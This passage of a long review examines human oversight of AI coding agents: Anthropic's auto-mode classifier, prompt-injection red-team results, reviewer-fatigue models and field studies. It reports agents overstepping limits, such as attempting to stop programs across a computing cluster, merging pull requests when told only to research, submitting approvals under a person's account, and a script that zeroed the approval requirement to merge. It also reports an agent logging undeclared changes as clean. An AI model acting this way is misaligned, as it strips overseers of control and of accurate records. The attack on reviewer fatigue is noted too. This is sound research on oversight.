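A cautious company could require both checks, so that an action ran only if the classifier and the user each approved it. In this study, adding the tester's check to the classifier's would have stopped six more commands than the classifier alone, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding the classifier's check to the tester's would have stopped 800 more than the tester alone. To catch the extra six, the testers had to answer every prompt in their sessions.

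In the table, testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. This suggests that people and classifiers make some of the same mistakes, so each is less able to catch the other's. Perhaps both were more likely to let through commands that looked less alarming.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' results in the table. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over long sessions, while the classifier's stayed level, so late in a session the testers would probably have added even less than six in 1,053. But even at the start, about five in six approved a command they should have refused, so most of them may not have been reading the commands at all.

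Vonk (2026) writes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that the whole argument for the change rests on the fact that users approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The tester study is stronger evidence than either figure, because every planted command should have been refused.

Anthropic, which sells the product, designed the study. The testers were professionals who had none of their own code at stake and may have learned to get through tasks quickly. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the results can't show whether everyone catches one such command in seven or a seventh of people catch them all. If some people do catch them all, auto mode would be worse for them on this test, because it misses 11%.

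The planted commands may also have been easy for the classifier to catch, because they replaced a prompt in the middle of an unrelated task and presumably nothing in the conversation seemed to authorise them. In March, the classifier had the most trouble when the user had said something that sounded like permission. A fairer comparison would use ambiguous requests and include people who were trying to review each one properly.

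The study does not report false alarms either, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March makes such overblocking fairly unlikely, but it came from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own employees. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, finds at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

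### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode on real work from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade each one on two scales. The first measured how serious any harm was, from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that caused harm rated 7 or higher, such as deleting records from a live database. Of the auto mode sessions, 2.4% did.

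The difference is large, and it concerns actual harm rather than planted commands. But users chose which mode to work in, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. In March, the company had advised them not to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode. Users who followed that advice would have done their most dangerous work in manual sessions, where an error was more likely to reach a live database.

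The rates are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions in auto mode and 381 in manual mode, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though both modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the company does not say how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

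The grader is also a model, and to count an action as unrequested, it has to judge whether the user's words covered it. That judgement was the hardest for the classifier in March. If a harmful action got past the classifier, the classifier may have read too much into what the user wrote. A similar model grading the session might make the same mistake and leave the action out of auto mode's 2.4%. Having people grade a sample of the sessions, without knowing which mode each one used, would help to show whether this happened.

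Users may have approved few of the actions in some manual sessions, because Claude Code doesn't ask about commands that an allow-rule covers. By June, about half of command-line users had such a rule. The comparison may therefore show that auto mode is safer than manual mode as people had configured it. That is useful for choosing a default, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier judges better than a person who reads the request.

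### Outside testers, and OpenAI's version

Anthropic also paid two outside organisations to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After the classifier's developers made changes in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That result includes attacks the developers had never seen, so they could not have tailored their fixes to them. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

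The second organisation, Trajectory Labs, compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, which has an automated approver of its own called Auto-review. The test measured prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, hoping that it will follow them. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each:

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code with auto mode (three models) | 0% |
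| Claude Code in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with full access and no review | 19.03% |

Auto-review appears to help, since attacks succeeded less than a third as often with it as without it. Claude Code did better, but little of that was due to auto mode, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack even with the checks turned off. The test is therefore good evidence about the models but very weak evidence about which approver is better. Both products also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the companies' own versions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared, and the test did not cover overreach.

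### Objections to the new default

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, criticised auto mode on the day it launched. Willison (2026) wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses they can reach. A sandbox enforces the same limits every time, whereas a classifier may judge similar actions differently. He pointed out that auto mode's exceptions let Claude install packages that a project already lists, so users aren't protected if someone has tampered with one of those packages, as had happened in a case reported on the morning of the launch.

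Anthropic replies to this sort of criticism that sandboxes take work to configure and interfere with tasks that need the network. Sandboxes also don't check whether the user wanted an action that falls within the limits. An agent with legitimate access to a shared server can still delete the wrong branch. But sandboxes and the classifier work together, and someone worried about tampered packages or stolen passwords has good reason to use both. Anthropic recommended isolated environments for auto mode in March but didn't repeat the advice in its August announcement. By then its staff sounded much more confident. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that almost everyone there used auto mode and that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

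Vonk's objection is about responsibility. He had already moved all his work to auto mode in June, knowing what it did, and wrote that "if it went wrong that was on me". But a default also applies to people who never thought about it. Vonk still thinks users should configure it themselves.

Anthropic has a fairly good answer to this on safety. Manual approval was also a default that applied to people who hadn't thought about it, and it did little to protect those who clicked through the prompts. The answer is weaker on responsibility, because someone who installs Claude Code and starts typing has accepted very little, while someone who switches on auto mode has accepted a risk she could have learned about.

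Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of AI agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus, agree that people can't approve every step of long tasks. They recommend relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Auto mode may meet that standard if Anthropic's tests of the product in general are enough. But Claude hasn't yet demonstrated its reliability on a new user's project, and the classifier has no information about that project's servers and data beyond what the user or her organisation has described. Bengio and colleagues also expect the organisations that deploy agents to match oversight to how risky and reversible each action is, but an individual developer who downloads the software has to do that herself.

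### What is left for the user

The August announcement ends by recommending that users still review Claude's actions themselves when those actions make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The documentation similarly describes auto mode as suitable when the user trusts "the general direction" of a task, but not as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations.

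To follow this advice, the user has to recognise a high-stakes task before it starts. She can then switch to manual approval with a keystroke, or write a rule that forces a prompt before particular commands. This is reasonable to ask of someone about to update a bank's payment system, because she knows the task is risky. She will also face fewer prompts than she used to, so she may read them. The rules are less dependable than they look, because they match the text of a command and Claude can sometimes get the same result with a different one.

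The advice doesn't help much with overreach, because users can't arrange to review an action they have no reason to expect. In one incident inside Anthropic, partway through a long session, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. It had also lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier stopped Claude. A user would have switched to manual approval beforehand only if they had foreseen this. Olson and Sarter's pilots had the same trouble with automation that did more than they expected.

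The user's duty has therefore changed from judging each action to choosing a suitable mode, setting limits to guard against dangers she can foresee, and checking the results. If she lets Claude update a live database unattended, against the vendor's explicit advice, it is fair to blame her for the damage. If she asks for a small change to a test file and the classifier allows something destructive, it is much harder to say what she should have done differently. Who pays for the damage is a separate question and depends partly on the vendor's contract terms.

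Claude Code users can give up permission prompts by using bypass mode or auto mode. The first time someone uses bypass mode, a warning asks her to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks, and the program closes if she declines. The first time a session starts in auto mode by default, she sees a notice with a link to the documentation but doesn't have to agree to anything.

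The user also no longer leaves a record of approving each action, as she did by clicking. Since 15 October, organisations that collect Claude Code's activity logs have been able to see which mode a session was in and whether the classifier or a permission rule decided on an action. An investigator with these logs can at least avoid mistaking the classifier's decision for the user's.

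## Studies of people supervising AI agents

Auto mode shows people fewer prompts, and its safety depends partly on whether they pay more attention to the ones that remain. Several studies from 2026 looked at how people supervise agents in ordinary work and in experiments with planted faults. None found that people refuse more when an agent asks them less often, but only one experiment tested this directly.

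### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with agents from before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions behind them let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with about 10 sessions' experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

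Anthropic thinks experienced users changed how they supervise Claude. In its view, new users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may instead have stopped paying attention after hundreds of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

The interruptions support Anthropic's reading, since a person who isn't watching can't interrupt, but less strongly than they seem to. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user who has turned off approvals can only interrupt, so the second user could interrupt more often even if both were equally watchful. People also rarely interrupted because of danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections, and the next, in 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too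 much. Someone can watch closely whether the work is going well and still miss a command that exposes a password.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. This is weak evidence of poor supervision, because half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and most turns probably need no correction.

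The rise in automatic approval also has more than one possible cause. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have wanted fewer prompts from the start but taken a while to change the setting. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published them in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may always have been more willing to delegate.

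Claude provided some of the supervision in these records by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Auto mode encourages Claude to ask fewer clarifying questions, so the February figures may overstate how much supervision there is now.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

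Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about their habits. Of those who carefully reviewed their agents' code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. So did 67% of the less careful reviewers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A manager who knows that a developer reads every line of code can therefore infer almost nothing about whether she reads approval prompts.

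Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve the remaining requests unread more often, rather than compensating by checking them more closely. The study compared the autonomy developers allowed in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven kinds of action unread. In 48 of the 77 pairs, more autonomy went with more unread approval. Developers who allowed more autonomy were also no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access.

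Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without reading them, compared with 43% of those who had not. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Because the survey relied on self-reports, the gap may also reflect that people who think about these risks are more aware of their own lapses, or more willing to admit them.

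Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often approved destructive commands or access to secret files without reading the request. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It may also be that careful developers both inspect diffs and read requests before approving them.

### Why repeated approval is not a preference

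The interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggest several reasons to hesitate before an agent stops asking a user about a kind of command, even if she has approved it fifty times. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything.

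Approval also depends on where the agent is working. Most respondents (82%) were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects. A user who clicks "allow" may trust the command, rely on the sandbox to contain any damage, or just be in a hurry. If she approves fifty deletions in a test environment that she can rebuild in a minute, an AI approver trained on those clicks might allow the same deletion on a live server, where she would have refused it.

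Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limit they had tried to set. A "deny" button doesn't show whether the person objects only to that command or to the whole approach.

### Faults that pass the tests

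*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch a coding agent's mistakes by planting mistakes in its code. Surveys can't measure this, because people don't know about the mistakes they miss. Each of the 36 programmers got six short Python tasks and an agent that wrote the first version. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it was wrong and failed an automatic test, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent fault, meaning that it was wrong but passed the test. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

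In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. They did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks, but checked something that depended on the task's requirements in only 40. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the fault, though in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. Some had asked the agent to check its own code or to write the tests, which looks like verification but may leave the programmer knowing no more than before.

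Programmers who missed a silent fault still rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Dissanayake and colleagues also had participants wear gaze-tracking glasses to see whether a computer could detect inattention as it happened. Across all the silent-fault tasks, people who fixed the fault moved their eyes less often than those who missed it. But among the 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other, that difference disappeared or reversed. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish fixed faults from missed ones either.

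Time was a better sign of whether participants would fix the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. They also spent 62% of the time without typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Software that measured attention by counting keystrokes and clicks could easily give higher scores to people who were paying less attention.

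Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent fault came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It fits the flight-simulator finding that people check a machine less when it is consistently reliable. If the effect is real, it is a problem for people who use reliable agents, because when only 3 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, any alertness from one problem would be gone well before the next.

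Feedback may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice and suspicion could also explain some of the improvement. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, and concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". Most people using an agent at work aren't scored and have no such reason for suspicion.

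### Do people who see fewer prompts become stricter?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment by Ting Yan with 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of emails, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant tried to take, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

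One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first, allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participant. People in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information).

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved | All overreach blocked |
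| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved each action (34 people) | 18 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model reviewed first (44 people) | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules (35 people) | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The second group is the most informative about automated approvers. Its model screened actions nearly as well as one could ask, passing all seven overreach actions to the participants along with only three necessary ones. Overreach therefore made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% in the first group. These participants refused slightly less than the first group, though the difference could easily be chance. One would expect the opposite if people read more carefully when more of the prompts matter.

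The second group seems to have spent longer on each decision. Dividing each group's average time on prompts by the number of prompts gives 12 seconds per prompt in the second group and 8 in the first. Overreach may take longer to think about, but the extra time didn't lead to more refusals.

A likely reason is that the prompts gave participants no new information. Each described the action neutrally and didn't mention that a model had chosen to escalate it, or why. Participants also didn't find out during the day which of their approvals had been mistakes, whereas the programmers who improved in the second half of their experiment had just seen their results. People might judge escalated actions better if the approver explained why it escalated them, but this experiment didn't test that.

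The group that set its own rules did worst. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

This approval rate was high partly because the strictest people had chosen "never" for some categories, so they didn't see those prompts and couldn't lower the rate by refusing them. But even if people had refused every overreach action that their rules kept them from seeing, the rate would still be 54%, well above the first group's 40%. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't show whether it did. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings did not reliably differ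 between groups.

These figures depend on what counts as overreach. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The task hadn't mentioned this call, but a helpful human assistant might well make it. Excluding it lowers the approval rates to about 32%, 40% and 61% but doesn't change their order. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only reliable difference in blocking was between people who set rules and people who approved each action. No real money or messages were at stake.

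The day was also short enough that approving actions was unlikely to tire anyone. People in the first group spent less than two and a half minutes on their 18 prompts. Per-action approval might work much worse after 500 prompts.

### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple formula to explore what fatigue would do. Reliability here means the probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action when she sees it. For her ℓ-th review it is

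r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. The slope is how much reliability she loses with each further review, and r_min is the lowest her reliability can fall. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to her 25th review. By the 45th, 20 reviews past capacity, her reliability has fallen by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, to 0.6. At the 65th it reaches the floor of 0.2, and from then on she misses four dangerous actions in five.

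In the earlier example, three of 1,000 requests are dangerous. If the agent asks about every request, the reviewer is at her worst for more than 930 of them. If the dangerous ones fall at random, she catches each with a probability of about 24%, so on average she stops fewer than one of the three. If an automated approver instead escalates only 30 requests, including two of the dangerous ones, she is fresh for nearly all of them and will almost certainly stop both. The third dangerous action runs without her seeing it, but the outcome is still much better. This arrangement does as well as asking about everything even if the 30 requests include only about a quarter of the dangerous ones.

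Escalating too little is dangerous too, because whatever the approver allows by mistake gets no review at all. Somewhere in between is a rate that lets the least danger through. Turan looked for it by simulating reviews of 125 coding-agent actions that a language model had scored for risk:

| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
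| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The rates are high because Turan chose hard cases, two thirds of them dangerous enough to need approval or a block. In real work, where nearly all requests are harmless, the best escalation rate would probably be far lower.

An attacker could also tire the reviewer deliberately. Suppose someone hides one malicious command behind 50 harmless ones, and the approver escalates 88% of harmless commands. The reviewer has then answered 44 prompts when the malicious one arrives, and her reliability is 0.6, so the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the approver escalates only 26% of harmless commands, she has answered 13 prompts and catches the malicious one. The attacker would need about 100 harmless commands before her reliability began to fall.

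The study was entirely simulated, with no human reviewers, and Turan states that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. If their reliability stayed constant, asking them about everything would be safest. The formula also does not account for recovery, so breaks do not restore a reviewer's reliability.

The most doubtful assumption in Turan's model may be that the reviewer starts out perfect. Anthropic's 1,053 testers, described in the previous section, refused only about 17% of the planted commands even early in a session, which is below the model's floor. Showing such people fewer prompts would not be enough. The model also counts only how many reviews someone has done. The programmers' results suggest that how recently a reviewer saw the agent fail may also matter. If so, even a few prompts could leave her less vigilant if all of them were harmless.

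### Losing the ability to check

Fatigue wears off overnight, but supervising agents may also cause a slower loss of skill. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators lose skills they don't use. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think this is happening to people who use agents, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes knowledge of the work and the habit of questioning it, which people normally develop by doing the work. If the agent does it for them, they get less practice, and newcomers may never acquire the skill.

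Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add a danger that Bainbridge did not face. Companies often train AI models on human feedback and measure agents partly by how often users approve their actions. Tired or unskilled users approve more readily. If developers count those approvals as success, training could favour agents that produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make careful review even rarer. This is a reasonable worry about any system that learns from clicks, but they present it as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

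The evidence that using AI erodes people's skills is suggestive at best. Mitchell and colleagues cite early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, studies of overreliance on AI, and developers' own accounts of losing focus. None of this measures whether people become worse at supervising agents after a year of using them. In the programming experiment, participants who were more skilled in Python found more silent faults, so losing that skill would matter. But participants with more experience of AI agents found about as many faults as those with less, which is some evidence against a decline. The experiment tested only 36 participants, once each, so it could easily have missed a gradual one.

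In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

### Remedies, and a reply

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Some would make people think when they decide, such as having them record their own view before they see the agent's, or asking what assumption their approval depends on. Others would save their attention by grouping related actions into one review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for output volume alone.

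Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. This has better support than most of the list, because it gives people a visible failure and feedback on their performance, both of which seemed to help the programmers. But if the benefit fades after one correct task, an employer would have to plant errors very often, and each one takes time. Measuring how long people spend on reviews would take less time and might also work, since the programmers took much longer when they succeeded. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a user who knows she is being timed could leave a prompt on the screen without reviewing it.

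Many of these remedies require an organisation. A freelance developer, for example, has no colleague to rotate with. Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved, but most people who use agents review work they benefit from themselves.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology lab to argue that a supervisor needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to step in before harm is done. Products tend to concentrate on the last of these, but a pause button is little use to a supervisor who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to provide better information and controls, and the organisations that use them to give supervisors enough time, training and authority. Without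 these, they warn, users take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objections that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, that better tools will solve the problem, and that well-trained agents will eventually not need supervision. The second is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on people becoming more attentive or agents becoming perfect. If software made an agent's mistakes visible and reversible, a lapse of attention would do much less harm. For example, an experimental file system built by Zhong and colleagues holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before, 99% of the time, and interrupted users less. In 11 other tasks, the researchers hid a harmful side effect. The agents noticed and reversed it in eight, and in the other three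 the user could still reject the changes.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend some of these tools themselves. But they argue that explanations and logs help only people who still have the skill and energy to use them, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.

That reply is weaker against tools that undo damage than against tools that explain it, because a user needs little expertise to restore a deleted folder. But no such tool can undo a leak, and someone still has to review the changes at the end, which is close to what the programmers were doing when they missed 61% of the silent faults. In the three tasks where the agents did not reverse the damage, they had mistaken it for part of the job. To reject it, a user would have to know what she had wanted and notice that the agent had done something different.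 She may not need to be a good programmer for that, but she does need to understand her project, which gets harder if agents have written most of it.

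## Approvals given by agents in a person's name, and who feels responsible

Many companies require a second person to approve each software change before it goes into the product. The rule is meant to stop a careless or dishonest employee from altering the product alone, and it leaves a record that outsiders can inspect. In October 2026, the technical lead of a small London company examined what that record could prove once agents were approving changes from his account.

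### The second-person rule at Bashi AI

Bashi AI makes software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over its clients' data. Under SOC 2, companies should authorise, test and approve software changes in a controlled way. Bashi chose to show this by having a second person approve each change, which SOC 2 doesn't require. An auditor can't watch engineers at work, so she asks who approved a given change and whether it had passed its tests first. Bashi gets the answers from GitHub, where it keeps its code.

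Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined all 786 pull requests that the company merged (added to its code) between 21 July and 16 October. He linked 657 of them to agents. The team consisted of Manji and two engineers, and Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests, and another did the merges. All the sessions used his GitHub login because no agent had its own account.

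At first, administrators could merge changes without approval, and they usually did. The team began working under the rule on 28 September, with some exceptions, and from 3 October GitHub enforced it on every merge into the main version of the code. There were 263 such merges by 16 October, excluding routine updates by a bot. Each had passed the required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's, so Bashi formally complied with its rule every time.

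In 71 of the 263 merges (27%), however, the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also showed signs of an agent's work on the engineer's side. In those cases, an auditor would see an engineer proposing a change and the technical lead approving it, even though one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval. From 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 of his colleagues' pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval.

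Manji had set this up deliberately. The reviewing agent examined a change, confirmed that the tests had passed, and approved it. Sometimes it was passing on a decision he had already made, and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which, so any number of those 71 changes, from none to all, could have been approved without a person considering them first.

### What the record leaves out

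GitHub records which account approved a change, when, and which revision (the exact version of the code) it approved. Manji also had transcripts of his agents' sessions, which show what commands they issued. Even with both, he could not reconstruct the whole process:

| Step | What the records show | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the change | Some signs of agents' work | How much an agent wrote |
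| Reviewing it | The agent's own review | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
| Submitting the approval | The account, time, revision and agent session | Nothing important |
| Merging it | The account, and usually the agent session | Who gave the instruction |

The second-person rule exists to guarantee the decision that is missing here. An auditor would probably have even less information than Manji did, because Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days.

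The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but an engineer had not necessarily read every line. One of the two engineers told Manji that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. The engineer still made a real decision, but a narrower one than an auditor might assume, because someone checking an agent's findings can easily miss what the agent overlooked. Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code under review. In one case, a test that had passed on GitHub failed in three of an engineer's five runs.

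The conditions on an approval can also go unrecorded. On 16 October, the same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged through Manji's account without the fix.

Manji's login let agents change the approval rule itself. On 29 September, before GitHub enforced the rule consistently, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Every change to these settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. In August, an agent had merged two pull requests although Manji had told it only to do research and report back. He discovered the merges by chance.

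Data from public projects can't show how often agents give approvals in a person's name. Chung (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, analysed 29,585 pull requests involving five coding agents and found that people still made almost all the final merges, even with tools whose agents started at least 96% of the work. But an agent using a colleague's login, as at Bashi, could be counted as a person in such data. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their data received no review, and that agents did most of the reviewing of the rest.

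Engineers want to know who is responsible for a change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that most had less initial trust in AI-written pull requests and paid more attention to the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent. At Bashi, one engineer gave only 2 out of 5 for knowing whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request.

### Separating the account from the decision

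Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, so that their actions no longer appear under a person's name. That isn't enough by itself, because GitHub lets any account that can open pull requests also review them. He therefore suggests requiring each change to be approved by someone on a list that includes only people. Agents could still comment and merge changes, but only people could change this rule. He also wants teams to record which agent session submitted each action and who made the decision behind it.

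An agent must not be able to write that last record itself. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, show why in a study of their own work with Claude Code. After each group of tasks, the agent in charge checked for file changes that no task had declared and was supposed to stop if it found any. It reported such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those 11. It also recorded some other undeclared changes as clean. Most of the 11 came from the researchers' own requests or the computer's normal activity, so the failures to stop may have done little harm. But an auditor using the agent's log would have been relying on the agent's judgement of its own work.

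Manji's other suggestions are simpler. Teams should define what an approval means, for example that the approver checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but did not necessarily read every line. Reviewers who would approve only on a condition should request changes instead. Teams should also occasionally ask reviewers what they actually read.

Separate accounts would at least show that a person had submitted the approval, but not that the person had thought about it. Manji could still have approved changes as automatically as people answer other prompts, although her workload at Bashi would not have forced her to, since 86 approvals come to about six per working day. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) notes a broader objection, that reading code leaves no natural trace and that a compulsory record would show compliance instead of judgement. This is a good argument against making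 reviewers fill in long forms, but a weaker one against recording whether a person or an agent made the decision, which takes a few seconds. Nobody at Bashi can now recover that information.

The case covers three people at one company, and enforcement had lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, manages the two engineers he surveyed, and chose which incidents to report. He had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so he couldn't check whether agents had also submitted any of the engineers' approvals. No auditor has assessed the evidence. But he has little obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in his own company's controls, and the main counts come from GitHub's records matched against the transcripts. Most of his remedies are untested. Three days after the study ended, the agents were still using his account, though he planned to change this before the audit.

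### Feeling responsible with only one option

The Bashi records can't show how responsible Manji felt for approvals he hadn't submitted himself. How responsible people feel matters for safety as well as for blame, since students who were accountable for accuracy made fewer errors with an automated aid. Only one of the experiments on felt responsibility and blame described below gave people something close to an approval step. The others apply to approval by analogy.

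In that experiment, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026, *Don't blame me*) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions or only from the four, two or one that an AI system had not greyed out as unsafe. People with one option could only accept or reject the system's choice, much like a user at an approval prompt.

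In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People given only one option felt less responsible for the crash than people in the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and understood less about it, but they didn't hold the system's developer any more responsible. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

Offering a single option also made people faster and more accurate, because the system always left the right action available in the first nine emergencies. People rejected the single option in only 22 of about 700 decisions. A company that cared only about preventing crashes would therefore choose this design, even though it made supervisors feel least responsible.

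The drone task is only partly comparable to approval prompts, because rejecting the drone's only option didn't solve the emergency. Refusing an agent's command usually prevents the harm, so users have a more meaningful choice and may feel more responsible for it. They may feel less responsible if refusing seems pointless, for example because the agent will find another way to do the same thing. The participants were also new to the task and had nothing real at stake.

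### Giving an instruction and causing the result

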